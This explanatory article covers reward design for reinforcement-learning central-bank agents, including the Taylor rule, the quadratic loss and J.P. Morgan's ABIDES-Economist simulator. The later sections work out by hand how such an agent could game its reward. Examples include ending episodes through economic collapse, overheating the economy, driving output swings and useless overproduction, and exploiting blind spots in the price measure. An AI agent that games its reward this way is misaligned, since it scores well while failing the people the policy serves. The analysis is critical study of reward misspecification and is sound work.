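# Reward Design for Learned Central-Bank Agents: Inflation Targets, Output Goals and Gaming in Simulated Economies

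## Central bank goals and agents that learn by reward

A learned central-bank agent is a program that sets the interest rate in a simulated economy and improves by trial and error. After each simulated quarter, the program receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. Researchers build these agents to look for interest-rate rules that keep inflation and output steadier than the simple formulas economists have used since the 1990s. The results depend heavily on how the researchers write the reward, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high total, which may not be the behaviour they intended.

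### From the interest rate to prices

A central bank steers the economy mainly through the policy rate, the very short-term interest rate it sets. The Bank of England pays this rate on the deposits that commercial banks keep with it, so those banks have no reason to lend to anyone else for less. Expectations of future policy rates then affect the interest rates on mortgages, business loans and savings accounts. *About a rate of (general) interest* (Burr and Willems, 2024) describes the effects of a rate rise. Households borrow less and save more. Firms put off investment, house and share prices tend to fall, and a stronger pound makes British exports more expensive abroad. Total spending falls, and because customers are scarcer and workers are easier to find, wages and prices rise more slowly. Economists call the link from idle capacity to lower inflation the Phillips curve. The Bank of England's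 *How do higher interest rates help to lower inflation?* says that a rate rise usually takes up to two years to have its effect.

The policy rate can affect output only because prices and wages are slow to change. If every shop and employer adjusted them at once, a rate cut would raise prices and leave output unchanged. Burr and Willems report that only about 20% of British prices changed in any given month before the pandemic, and that employers typically reset wages once a year. So firms at first respond to extra demand by producing more. Once prices have caught up, the effect on output is gone and growth depends on productivity and population, so a central bank can't permanently raise output by keeping interest rates low.

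Natural output, which many economists call "potential output", is the output an economy can sustain without inflation speeding up or slowing down. The output gap is actual output minus natural output, usually in per cent of natural output. When the gap is positive, factories and workers are running beyond their most efficient pace and prices come under upward pressure, while a negative gap means that capacity stands idle. Jahan and Mahmud, in *The Output Gap*, an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, regard neither as ideal. They also stress that nobody can observe natural output. Statisticians estimate it, for instance by drawing a smooth trend through past output, and the estimate is least certain for the most recent quarters, the ones a central bank cares about.

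### The quadratic loss

Economists usually write a central bank's goal as a loss, a number that the bank should keep small. Carney (2017), in *Lambda*, a lecture given as governor of the Bank of England, sets out the standard version, which in words is:

loss = (inflation − target)² + λ × (output gap)²

Suppose inflation is 4%, the target is 2%, the output gap is −1% and λ, the output weight, is 0.5. The inflation part is (4 − 2)² = 4, the output part is 0.5 × (−1)² = 0.5, and the loss for that quarter is 4.5. The bank aims to minimise the sum of these losses over time, with later quarters counting somewhat less.

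Squaring removes the sign, so inflation of 0% is penalized as much as inflation of 4%, and a gap of +1% as much as a gap of −1%. For inflation, this matches the British target, which Carney describes as symmetric, meaning the Bank cares as much about a shortfall as about an overshoot. Squaring also penalizes large misses disproportionately. One quarter that misses the inflation target by two points is penalized as much as four quarters that miss it by one, so a bank with this objective will accept many small deviations to avoid a big one.

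Penalizing deviations above and below target equally is more contentious for output than for inflation, because it counts unusually high employment as a failure. The standard justification is that output above its natural level pushes inflation up and can't last. In *Optimal Inflation Targeting With Anchoring*, Michl and Rowthorn propose a different loss that treats high employment as a social benefit, with separate constraints to stop the bank from exploiting it.

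The output weight λ determines how much inflation the bank will accept to protect production. At λ = 0 only inflation counts, and the loss in the example falls to 4. At λ = 2 it rises to 6. *Inflation Targeting and Output Stabilisation* (1999), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, uses the usual names, strict inflation targeting for λ = 0 and flexible inflation targeting for anything above it. Mervyn King, later governor of the Bank of England, called a policymaker of the strict kind an "inflation nutter". According to the same paper, every inflation-targeting central bank appears to have been flexible to some degree in practice.

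How much λ matters depends on the kind of shock. A slump in demand lowers both inflation and output, and a lower policy rate raises both, so the bank has little to trade off. But a jump in energy prices raises inflation directly, and the bank can push it back down only by holding output below its natural level. Carney's condition for the best compromise in this case is that the inflation overshoot should equal λ/κ times the output shortfall, where κ is the effect of the output gap on inflation. With λ = 0.5 and κ = 0.25, the ratio is 2, so an overshoot of two points goes with a shortfall of 1%, as in the example above. After such a shock, a bank with that λ can have a loss of 4.5 even when it makes the best compromise, so a high loss doesn't prove that it made a bad decision.

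### The Taylor rule as a benchmark

The loss scores outcomes. It contains no instruction about where to set the rate, and for that economists often turn to a formula from Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*:

policy rate = inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2

Inflation is the rate over the previous four quarters, and the final 2 is an assumed normal interest rate after subtracting inflation. The formula gives 4% when inflation is 2% and the output gap is zero, and 4 − 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 6.5% when inflation is 4% and the gap is −1%.

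Inflation appears twice in the rule, so each extra point of inflation raises the policy rate by 1.5 points. This matters because spending responds mainly to the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If the bank raised its rate by less than the rise in expected inflation, real borrowing costs would fall just when the bank meant to raise them. Some authors write the same rule with the inflation terms combined into one, with a coefficient of 1.5.

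Taylor picked round numbers for ease of discussion and found that the formula closely tracked the US Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992, apart from a deviation after the 1987 stock-market crash. The paper doesn't recommend following the formula mechanically. Because the formula is simple and has a long record, researchers who train a central-bank agent nearly always compare the result with some version of it.

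### One simulated quarter

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make better decisions by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025) describes this procedure for a central bank, and an example covering a single quarter is enough to illustrate it.

The agent observes, say, inflation of 4% and an output gap of −1%. Its learned rule, the mapping from observations to interest rates that training produces, turns these two numbers into a policy rate of, say, 6.5%. During training the program adds some randomness to this choice, so it sometimes tries 6% or 7% in the same situation and learns from those results too. The simulator then calculates the next quarter from the old state of the economy, the new rate and a few random shocks. Suppose inflation comes out at 3.6% and the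 gap at −1.4%. If the designer has chosen the quadratic loss with λ = 0.5, the reward is the negative of that loss, −(1.6² + 0.5 × 1.4²) = −3.54.

The last step is to update the odds of choosing each rate. In the simplest algorithm that Flak describes, the program does this after the run ends. For each quarter, it adds up the rewards that followed and shifts the odds of the rate it chose according to that total. When the reward is a loss with its sign reversed, every total is negative, so the totals need to be compared with a baseline. Better algorithms therefore estimate the total reward that normally follows a given state and make a choice more likely if its total was higher. The agent never has access to the equations of the simulated economy, only to its record of states, rates and rewards.

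Researchers call one such run an episode. It ends after a fixed number of quarters, or earlier if the designer has added a stopping rule, for example for runaway inflation. Over an episode the agent's objective is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where each r is one quarter's reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives this as the general objective of reinforcement learning and offers a central bank learning an interest-rate rule as one example. The size of γ is not a technicality here. At 0.99, a reward eight quarters away keeps 92% of its weight. At 0.9 it keeps 43%. A rise in the policy rate hurts output fairly soon and may take two years to bring inflation down, so an agent with the lower discount factor would have much less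 reason to raise it.

Machine-learning researchers call the learned rule a "policy", which is confusing in a literature about monetary policy. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that "model" also means different things in the two fields. Econometricians use it for a set of restrictions that data could refute, while reinforcement-learning researchers use it for something closer to a simulator that a program can run.

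### Fitted and agent-based simulators

No central bank would let a program experiment on a real economy for thousands of years, so what an agent learns depends on the simulated one. A fitted simulator is a set of equations or neural networks that researchers have estimated from historical data. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, built a small one from American data for 1955 to 2025. Its equations predict next quarter's inflation, unemployment and output gap from this quarter's values and the policy rate, plus a random shock. Each quarter the agent may cut the rate by half a point, hold it or raise it by half a point, and an episode lasts up to 80 quarters. The reward is the negative of a quadratic loss, with weights of 1 on inflation's distance from 2%, 0.5 on unemployment's distance from 4.5%, and 0.1 on changes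 in the policy rate.

Wang and colleagues compared several learning algorithms in this economy. The best was one of the simplest, a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. Its total reward averaged −615 per episode, against −683 for the Taylor rule and −715 for never changing the rate. However, totals varied by several hundred points between episodes, and the table's lead over the runner-up, a neural network, was negligible by the usual statistical standard. A Taylor rule with a stronger response to inflation averaged −696, slightly worse than the original. As written, that variant is very aggressive. Its coefficient of 1.5 comes on top of inflation itself, so the rate moves by 2.5 points for each point of inflation.

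An agent-based simulator models separate households, firms and authorities that act on one another, instead of using a single set of equations for the whole economy. Inflation and output emerge from what these agents do. The agents may follow fixed rules or learn for themselves. Rawat describes an example in which 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a government that sets taxes all learn at the same time. Such simulators are useful for work on central banks because households and firms can change their behaviour when interest rates change. However, the designer has to choose each agent's goals and possible actions, and plausible parts don't guarantee an economy that resembles any real one. A fitted simulator takes its averages from data, but the way people respond is fixed in its coefficients.

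### Where the score and the aim can part

Any reward of this kind is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the designers want. Gaming means raising the reward through behaviour the designers would not count as success. Ordinary failure, such as when an agent trains badly and lets inflation drift, shows up as a low score, but gaming is harder to spot because the agent scores well.

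The reward formula may leave out something that people care about, or weigh it wrongly. Wang and colleagues concede that their weights are "somewhat arbitrary", and training could not have corrected them. A designer might also replace the penalty on the output gap with a production term, which increases the reward as output rises. The agent would then have a reason to push output above its natural level, whereas the quadratic loss would have penalized it for doing so. In their teaching slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number can express a goal at all, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible", though that flexibility also lets designers specify bad goals.

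Even when the goal is right, the output gap can be measured wrongly. Suppose the estimate of natural output is 1% too high. An economy running exactly at its natural level then shows a gap of −1% and, with λ = 0.5, a spurious loss of 0.5. The agent can remove that loss by overheating the economy by 1%. Inside a simulator the designer may know natural output exactly, and then the problem appears only when someone applies the learned rule to real data.

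An agent can also exploit the simulator and its episode rules. It can take advantage of a quirk in the equations that no real economy shares, or of the way a run ends. If every quarter brings a negative reward, a run that stops early adds up fewer of them, so causing an economic collapse that ends the run may raise the agent's total reward unless the designer penalises it. Good test scores are weak evidence against such exploits, because researchers often test the agent in the economy where they trained it. Wang and colleagues did so, and they say their comparison shows how well each algorithm optimises under known dynamics, not whether it is robust to changes in the real economy.

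Economists knew versions of these problems long before anyone trained an agent. Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart formulated while studying British monetary policy in the 1970s, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The Lucas critique, named after Robert Lucas, holds that relations estimated under one policy may change when the policy changes, because people adapt. The critique applies most directly to fitted simulators, and researchers have begun to examine it by testing learned rules in economies other than the one they trained in. Flak also uses a fitted simulator but keeps its parameters fixed whatever rule the agent adopts, and leaves the problem to later work.

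## J.P. Morgan's simulated economy and the central bank trained in it

One response to the Lucas critique is to let households and firms learn too, so that they and the central bank adapt to each other. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024), from J.P. Morgan's AI group, take this approach in *ABIDES-Economist*, a simulated economy of households, firms, a central bank and a government, any of which can train by reinforcement learning at the same time as the others. They criticize most earlier studies for training only one or a few kinds of agent. Their central bank has an unusual reward, which falls when annual inflation misses 2% and rises with the square of total production, with no penalty for producing too much.

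ABIDES-Economist extends ABIDES, a simulator of financial markets in which each trader is a separate program that receives information about the others only through messages. Dong, Dwarakanath and Vyetrenko (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Tax Credits on Households in Simulated Economic Systems*, had already adapted ABIDES to simulate a small economy with three households and one firm. When they gave each household a tax credit of $5,000 a quarter, the households with the least savings relative to their spending increased their purchases most, which resembles a pattern in JPMorgan Chase's data on American families. The central bank played little part in that study, whose published results concern households and taxes, but ABIDES-Economist uses almost the same reward for its own central bank.

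### One quarter, step by step

At the start of a quarter, each household observes the policy rate, the tax rate, any tax credit, its own savings, and the prices and wages at every firm. It chooses how many hours to work at each firm and how many units of each firm's product to request. The firms use this labor to produce goods, deliver what households have bought, and store the rest. They then set their prices and wages for the next quarter. Households pay their taxes and update their savings, the central bank sets the next policy rate, and the government sets the next tax rate and credits.

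Households, firms and the bank pick from lists of five values, which Dwarakanath and colleagues spaced evenly around typical American figures:

| Choice | Options | Basis for the middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Hours at each firm, per quarter | 0, 240, 480, 720, 960 | 40 hours a week for 12 weeks |
| Units requested from each firm | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | A pound of bread a week |
| Price per unit | $188, $255, $322, $389, $456 | Price of a pound of bread in May 2022, times 200 |
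| Hourly wage | $7.25, $19.65, $32.06, $44.46, $56.87 | Average hourly earnings in May 2022 |
| Policy rate | 0.25%, 1.625%, 3%, 4.375%, 5.75% | US federal funds rate |

The hours apply to each firm separately, so a household that picks the top option at two firms works 160 hours a week. The household's reward discourages this because it falls with the square of hours worked. The reward rises with consumption and savings, at a diminishing rate. With the published settings, doubling consumption raises the consumption part of the reward by about 59%.

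A household's savings follow this equation:

next savings = (1 + policy rate) × savings + wages − purchases − income tax + tax credits

For example, a household might start with $10,000 in savings and choose the middle option every time, with a policy rate of 3% and no tax credit. It would work 480 hours at each of two firms and earn about $30,778. It would pay $7,562 in tax at 24.57%, the fixed rate in one of the published scenarios, and spend $7,728 on 24 units at $322 each. With $300 of interest, its savings would rise to about $25,788.

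The policy rate affects this economy only through interest on savings, as there are no mortgages, business loans or exchange rate. In the example, the household would have received $25 in interest at the lowest rate and $575 at the highest, so the bank has little influence over it at first. That influence grows with the household's savings. Within four years of such quarters, the household would have more than $300,000, and the difference between the lowest and highest rates would be worth over $16,500 a quarter, more than half its wages before tax. The difference is this large partly because the equation, as printed, applies the full rate every quarter, although the list of rates comes from annual figures, and 5.75% a quarter compounds to 25% a year.

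Each firm produces according to

production = shock factor × (skilled hours)^α

where skilled hours are hours multiplied by the worker's skill at that firm. The main published scenarios have two households and two firms. One firm stands for technology, with α = 2/3, and the other for agriculture, with α = 1. One household is twice as productive per hour at the technology firm, and all other skills are equal. If both households work 480 hours at each firm and the shock factor is 1, the technology firm receives 1,440 skilled hours and makes about 128 units. The farm receives 960 and makes 960 units.

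The shock factor stands for luck and outside events. It starts at 1, and each quarter it becomes

(last quarter's factor)^0.97 × e^shock

where the shock is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. A good quarter therefore fades slowly, and several in a row build on one another. After ten years, a factor of 1.5 or of two-thirds is nothing unusual, so production moves a good deal for reasons that no interest rate can influence.

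Goods that nobody buys go into storage:

next inventory = inventory + production − sales

A firm can't sell more than the inventory it carried over from the previous quarter. If households request more than that, the firm divides its stock in proportion to their requests. Inventories start at zero, so by these equations nobody can buy anything in the first quarter. Shortages at the farm are unlikely later, since two households can request at most 48 units a quarter and the farm makes 960 at normal hours.

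A firm's reward is its revenue minus its wage bill and a charge for unsold stock. In the published settings, the charge is 10% of the stock's value at the current price. A firm with a lot of unsold stock therefore has two reasons to cut its price, since it may sell more and the lower price reduces the charge.

The order of these steps determines how quickly a change in the policy rate can affect the bank's reward. Firms don't observe the policy rate, so it can affect prices only through what households do. The rate the bank sets at the end of one quarter reaches households in the next, when they choose their hours and purchases, and production responds in that same quarter. Firms then adjust their prices for the following quarter. The bank can therefore observe an effect on production one quarter before any effect on inflation.

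### The reward, raw and normalised

The bank observes total production and the total price of goods in the current quarter and the four before it. From the prices it calculates the annual price ratio, which the papers call inflation and write as π:

π = total price now / total price four quarters earlier

The total price is the sum of the firms' prices, regardless of how much each firm sells. Suppose the technology firm charged $322 and the farm $255 a year ago, for a total of $577. If the farm has since raised its price by one step on its list, the total is now $644 and π is 1.116, or 11.6% inflation. This is the smallest possible increase from $577.

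The reward in its raw form is

reward = −(π − 1.02)² + λ × (total production)²

The inflation term matches the one in the quadratic loss, except that its sign is reversed and π is a ratio instead of a percentage. Missing the target by two points therefore gives a penalty of 0.02² = 0.0004 instead of 4. The output term is a bonus that grows with the square of the economy's output, not a penalty on the output gap, and natural output does not appear in the formula.

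In raw form the two parts are also wildly out of proportion. With both households at normal hours, the two firms make about 1,087 units, and with λ = 0.25 the production term comes to nearly 300,000. To help the agents learn, Dwarakanath and colleagues trained the bank on a normalised version:

reward = −(π − 1.02)² + λ × (total production / benchmark production)²

Benchmark production is what the firms would make if every household worked 480 hours at each firm, with equal skills and a shock factor of 1. In the two-firm economy, this is about 1,057 units. The 1,087 units in the example give a ratio of 1.03 and a production term of about 0.26, which is still more than 600 times the penalty for missing the inflation target by two points.

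The benchmark only sets the unit for measuring production and is not an estimate of natural output. The bank isn't penalized when production exceeds it. At twice the benchmark, the production term is four times as large as at the benchmark.

Dong and colleagues used the same formula with λ = 1, which gives the production term four times the weight. Their bank had the same inflation target and a similar list of rates, but it observed only the current price and the price four quarters earlier. Its episodes lasted 12 quarters in the tax-credit experiment. ABIDES-Economist extended the scenarios to 40 quarters and lowered λ to 0.25. Dwarakanath and colleagues attribute that value to the economist Lars Svensson's work on strategies for the Federal Reserve. They attribute the discount factor of 0.99 to a Bundesbank study that trained a central-bank agent on American data.

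### What the trained bank did

Most of the findings in the first ABIDES-Economist paper are about agents other than the central bank. The household that was better at technology work spent more hours at the technology firm and ended with higher savings. The farm, which had larger inventories, charged less than the technology firm. A government that learned to hand out tax credits gave more to the household with lower savings, as its reward encouraged.

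One experiment shows how loosely the simulation's numbers relate to any real economy. To imitate the arrival of large language models, Dwarakanath and colleagues gave the technology firm a positive shock that averaged 0.3 every quarter. The firm cut its price and raised its wage, which they explain as an effort to clear its growing stock. Under their equation for the shock factor, such a shock would triple the firm's output per skilled hour within a year and multiply it by about a thousand over ten years. The direction of the firm's response may be informative, but language models have not had an effect close to that size on any firm.

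This experiment also shows a limit of the simulator's answer to the Lucas critique. The agents trained without the shock and faced it only in testing, when their learned rules were fixed. They could respond to the new prices, wages and stocks they observed, but only in ways they had learned in the old economy. The same would be true if someone installed a different central bank after training. Households and firms would have to train again alongside it to adapt to its policy.

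Dwarakanath and colleagues used SHAP to analyze one of the central bank's decisions. SHAP splits a neural network's output for a particular input into contributions from each thing the network observed. These contributions add up to the difference between that output and a typical one. Total production had the largest influence on the policy rate, ahead of the current total price and an earlier one. Low production pushed the rate down, while the rise in prices pushed it up.

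Both effects match the Taylor rule, but Dwarakanath and colleagues explain the second in an unusual way. They argue that a lower rate raises production because households earn less on their savings and work longer to make up for it. This mechanism doesn't depend on extra borrowing and spending.

This explanation is plausible for a household with large savings, but the equations also allow the opposite. At a higher rate, each dollar saved from wages grows faster, which is a reason to work more now. A household in debt would also lose income from a rate rise, not from a cut. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the households have saved and what they have learned. Comparing a run with the rate held at 0.25% with one held at 5.75% would do much to settle the question, but the paper reports no such test.

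The SHAP result held only partly for a second bank, which Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024) trained with the same reward, λ and list of rates in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*. In the one decision they broke down, an earlier total price had the largest influence, followed by the current total price and then production. Prices had fallen and production was low, and both pushed the rate down. The two analyses give some support to the idea that these banks cut rates when production is low, but much less to the idea that production influences their decisions more than prices do, because the order changed between the banks and each analysis covers a single decision.

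### Two ways of training the same bank

The main purpose of that second paper was to compare two training methods. In independent learning, the usual approach, all agents update their rules at the same time. Each agent therefore learns in an economy that keeps changing as the others learn, and the rules they end up with are not guaranteed to be good responses to one another.

The alternative is an algorithm called Policy Space Response Oracles, or PSRO, where "policy" means a learned rule. It keeps a collection of rules for each of the four types of agent. In every round, it trains a new rule for each type while the other types draw at random from their existing rules. It then simulates the new combinations of rules, records the total rewards, and calculates a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of probabilities for choosing among the rules such that no type could gain by changing its own probabilities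 alone. In the next round's training, the other types draw their rules with these probabilities.

The procedure is slow because the number of new combinations grows with the cube of the round number. Eight rounds of 100 training episodes took about seven hours, while 4,000 episodes of independent learning took less than one hour on the same machine.

Dwarakanath and colleagues then tested each method's rules in 500 episodes of 40 quarters. The annual price ratio averaged 1.02, the target, under both methods. But independent learning produced some quarters of very high inflation, while PSRO kept inflation contained.

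The independently trained bank used all five interest rates, while the PSRO bank mostly avoided 1.625% and 4.375%. The PSRO bank moved among the lowest, middle and highest rates, so it changed the rate less often but in larger steps. It tended to set high rates when inflation was high and low rates when inflation was low.

An average of 1.02 is limited evidence of control, because an economy that spends half its quarters at a ratio of 0.92 and half at 1.12 has the same average, though it is never within nine points of the target. The reward does penalize these misses, because it squares each quarter's miss before adding them up. Under independent learning, if a few quarters had very high inflation and the overall mean was still 1.02, the mean of the other quarters must have been below target.

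The comparison also does not show how much the bank contributed to either result. Every agent, not just the bank, was trained by a different method in each economy, and the households and firms behaved differently too. Under PSRO, the less skilled household worked longer than the other, the two firms' prices moved closer together, and both firms paid the same low wage. Steadier inflation could have come from the firms' pricing as easily as from the bank's decisions. A control run with the policy rate fixed at 3% or set by a Taylor rule would have helped to separate the two, but the equilibrium study compares only its two training methods.

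The same difficulty affects the bank's reward. The PSRO bank received a higher reward in training than the independently trained bank, which may reflect steadier inflation, higher production or both. Households worked longer hours under PSRO, according to the paper's discussion of tax revenue, and longer hours raise the production term. The published totals combine the inflation and production terms, so they don't show how much each contributed.

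The paper uses regret to judge whether the rules were in equilibrium. An agent's regret is the amount it could gain by switching to another rule while everyone else kept theirs. Total regret under PSRO was close to zero as a percentage of total reward. It was higher under independent learning but still small. The government, for example, could have increased its total reward by only 0.06%. The calculation considers only the rules that the two methods found, so an agent with low regret might still gain from a rule that neither found. Even an equilibrium may be bad for the economy if one of the agents' rewards is badly designed.

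### Validation and the 2025 revision

Dwarakanath and colleagues present the simulator as a tool for "qualitative analysis of economic scenarios", not for accurate forecasting. To keep it plausible, they used parameters from published economic models where they could and built the lists of options around American data. They also checked that the trained economy reproduced two stylised facts, which are broad regularities that economists expect to find in data: people buy less of a good when its price is higher, and central banks raise interest rates when inflation is higher.

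Neither check is very thorough. For the first, the paper compares the two firms and finds that the one with the higher price sold less. That is consistent with the regularity, but the firms also differ in how much stock they have to sell, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price. The second check covers how the bank responds to the economy, but for an experiment on monetary policy, the most important regularity is how the economy responds to the policy rate. If higher rates don't eventually lower inflation in the simulator, a bank that raises them when prices rise only appears to be following good policy.

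The August 2025 revision of *ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Balch and Vyetrenko, 2024) puts more emphasis on validation. It adds a survey of stylised facts about individual households and firms and about whole economies, and reports that the trained economy produces data consistent with the relevant ones. It also uses the simulator to design rules for the central bank and the government, and reports that these outperform standard rule-based approaches. The abstract mentions no change to the bank's reward or its parameters. The squared production term and the λ of 0.25 are documented for the first version and for the equilibrium study.

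*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), a proposal for simulated economies whose agents reason in language, cites the revised ABIDES-Economist paper for its headline result, that learned policies can outperform rule-based ones. For the central bank, that comparison depends heavily on how performance is measured. The Taylor rule isn't designed to maximize production. If the measure is a reward that increases with production, a learned rule could score higher than the Taylor rule just because households work longer hours, even if inflation is no steadier. A fair comparison would first retrain the households and firms under the Taylor rule, then report inflation and production separately.

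## How the J.P. Morgan reward can be raised without stable prices or useful output

No published experiment shows a central bank exploiting the reward in ABIDES-Economist. The equations are simple enough, though, to work out by hand which economies would score well, and nobody would want to live in some of them. The figures that follow are calculations of this kind, not reported behaviour. They use the normalised reward with λ = 0.25:

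reward = −(π − 1.02)² + 0.25 × (production / benchmark)²

Unless stated otherwise, both households have equal skills and the shock factor is 1, so production equals the benchmark when everyone works the normal 480 hours at each firm. The bank could not bring about several of these economies by setting an interest rate on savings.

### One per cent of production against seven points of inflation

The production term is 0.25 when production is at the benchmark. If production rises by 1%, the term becomes 0.25 × 1.01² = 0.255025, a gain of 0.005025. An inflation miss of √0.005025 = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points, cancels this gain. The bank therefore receives the same reward for benchmark production and 2% inflation as for 1% more production and 9.1% inflation. With the λ of 1 that Dong and colleagues used, 1% more production offsets a miss of about 14 points.

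In the simulator, production often moves by much more than 1%, because households choose their hours in steps of 240. If one household works one step longer at the farm, production rises by 240 units, or 23% of the benchmark. That increase offsets the reward lost to an inflation miss of about 36 points in the same quarter.

This is partly because the reward measures inflation as a ratio. The penalty for missing the target by two points is therefore 0.0004, when it would be 4 in percentage points. If the designers had used percentage points for inflation and left the production term alone, 1% more production would have offset a miss of only 0.07 points.

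But small units are not a mistake in themselves. Svensson (2019), in *Monetary Policy Strategies for the Federal Reserve*, the work to which Dwarakanath and colleagues attribute their λ, also writes 4% as 0.04. Svensson's loss is

(inflation − target)² + ¼ × (GDP gap)²

where the GDP gap is the output gap. A gap of 1% costs ¼ × 0.01² = 0.000025, the same as an inflation miss of half a point. Fractions shrink both penalties 10,000-fold, so the trade-off between them stays the same. In the J.P. Morgan reward, only the inflation miss is a small fraction. Production enters as a number close to 1.

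Svensson derives the ¼ from a loss that weights inflation and unemployment equally, because the Federal Reserve describes its approach to the two goals as balanced. Svensson then assumes that unemployment is half a point too high for every 1% that GDP falls short, and squaring that half gives ¼. The ¼ therefore sets the weight of the GDP penalty relative to the inflation penalty. Dwarakanath and colleagues mistakenly applied the same number to a bonus for the level of production, where it has a different meaning.

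A little algebra separates the two. If g is the percentage by which production exceeds the benchmark, written as a fraction, then

λ × (1 + g)² = λ + 2λg + λg²

The first part is a constant that the bank receives whatever it does. The middle part is a plain bonus for every extra unit, and the last part is Svensson's output penalty with its sign reversed. Near the benchmark, the middle part is much larger than the last. At g = 1% it is 0.005, 200 times the last part.

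### Swings in output

The reversed penalty matters more when production swings widely. Suppose production alternates between half the benchmark and one and a half times the benchmark. Its average is the same as in an economy that stays at the benchmark, but its average square is (0.25 + 2.25) / 2 = 1.25, compared with 1 for the steady economy. After multiplying by λ, the difference adds 0.0625 to the bank's reward each quarter, enough to offset an inflation miss of 25 points every quarter.

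This holds for any pattern, because the average of a squared number equals the square of its average plus its variance. The bank thus earns λ times the variance of production, whereas under a quadratic loss with the same λ it would lose that amount. This reward therefore gives the bank a higher score for a boom and a slump every six months, which most people would regard as a failure of monetary policy.

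The households would resist such swings. Their reward falls with the square of hours worked, so the penalty for alternating between 240 and 720 hours at a firm is 25% larger than for working 480 hours each quarter. But they have no other reason to prefer steady hours, and the farm's production rises in direct proportion to hours, so swings there don't lower average output.

### Goods that nobody can buy

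At normal hours, the technology firm makes about 97 units a quarter (128 with the published skills) and the farm makes 960. The two households together can buy at most 48 units from each firm, or 96 in all, so at least 91% of production goes into storage. The bank earns the same reward for a stored unit as for one that a household consumes.

The farm soon holds far more stock than the households can buy. Even if both households bought as much as they could in every quarter after the first, the farm would still hold more than 36,000 units after ten years, enough to last them another 190 years at that rate.

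If the households produced only what they could buy, the farm would need 48 hours of work a quarter and the technology firm about 333. Total working time would fall to a fifth of normal with no loss of consumption. The households would be much better off, but the bank's production term would fall from 0.25 to 0.002.

The firms' reward penalizes unsold stock, but this does little to prevent overproduction. A firm can't turn workers away, because the production equation uses every hour that households offer. It can only lower its wage, which may lead households to offer fewer hours, or lower its price to sell more, up to the limit of 48. The problem is milder in Dong and colleagues' economy, where three households make about 130 units at normal hours but can buy only 72.

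The production term also adds units of different goods as if they were the same. At normal hours, one more hour at the farm produces one unit, while one more hour at the technology firm produces 0.07. If both households kept their total hours but moved all of them to the farm, production would rise to 1,920 units and the production term would rise from 0.25 to 0.82. The technology firm would make nothing, and the farm would add another 960 units a quarter to its unsold stock. National accounts avoid this problem by valuing goods at their prices. They also count unsold stock as output, but statisticians would be unlikely to value 36,000 unsaleable units at full price.

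### Blind spots in the price measure

The bank compares the total price with its value four quarters earlier, so it can't detect a pattern that repeats within a year. If both firms alternate between $188 and $456, the lowest and highest prices on their list, then prices more than double in one quarter and fall by 59% in the next. The annual price ratio is still always 1, so the penalty is 0.0004, the same as for prices that never change.

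The ratio can also hide a lasting rise in the cost of living. Suppose the farm raises its price from $188 to $456 while the technology firm cuts its price from $456 to $188. The sum of the two prices stays at $644, but a household that buys 24 units from the farm and 6 from the technology firm now pays $12,072 for what used to cost $7,248, an increase of 67%.

When the price ratio does move, the reward penalizes rises more than falls. If prices double in a year, the miss is 2 − 1.02 = 0.98 and the penalty is its square, 0.96. If they halve, the miss is 0.52 and the penalty is 0.27. Svensson instead measures inflation as the difference between the logarithms of the two price levels, which treats doubling and halving as equal and opposite. On that measure the penalties would be 0.45 for doubling and 0.51 for halving, which differ only because the target is above zero.

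The firms' price list also makes 2% inflation impossible in any year. With two firms, the total price moves in steps of $67 between $376 and $912, and the smallest possible rise, from $845 to $912, is 7.9%. With Dong and colleagues' single firm, the smallest rise is 17%. In any one quarter, the closest the bank can get to its target ratio of 1.02 is 1, or zero inflation. It can reach 1.02 only as an average over quarters that each miss the target.

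That average is also a poor measure because ordinary averages of ratios are always biased upward when prices fluctuate. When a price goes from $188 to $456 and back, the two ratios are 2.43 and 0.41, which average 1.42 even though the price ends where it began. If a single firm picked one of its five prices at random each quarter, prices would have no trend, but the annual price ratio would average 1.10. With two firms choosing independently, the average would be 1.05.

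Unstable prices can still meet the inflation target on average. Suppose both firms charge the same price as each other, $322 in half of all quarters, $255 in a quarter of them and $389 in the rest, in random order. Underlying inflation is zero, and in some years prices rise by more than half or fall by a third, yet the ratio averages 1.02. Both of Dwarakanath and colleagues' training methods produced the same average, so it can't show whether they controlled inflation well or prices merely fluctuated without a trend.

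The two-firm case also illustrates how little the inflation term affects the total reward. With completely random prices, the average penalty is about 0.11 a quarter. A 20% rise in production would offset this, and the bank could get that rise if households worked six days for every five they work now.

### Luck in the production term

Each firm's output depends on its own shock factor, which the bank can neither influence nor observe. A typical good shock in a single quarter raises the farm's output by about 10.5%, which lifts the production term from 0.25 to 0.30. That 0.05 gain is 125 times the penalty for missing the inflation target by two points. A typical bad shock lowers the term by about 0.04.

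Shocks also accumulate, so by the tenth year a farm with luck one standard deviation above normal would give the bank a production term of 0.52, and one with equally bad luck would give it 0.12, even if hours worked were the same in both cases. The expected term drifts upward during a run because squaring gives good luck more weight than bad. For the farm's output alone, the expected square is 36% higher by the fortieth quarter than it would be without shocks.

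None of this is gaming, because the bank can't cause a shock. Pure noise makes the best learned rule harder to find without changing which rule is best. The algorithm has to judge from a limited number of runs whether a higher total came from a better interest rate or a better harvest. Inflation control suffers most because it affects the total least. Dwarakanath and colleagues' 500 test runs average out much of the luck, but each new PSRO rule trained for only 100 runs.

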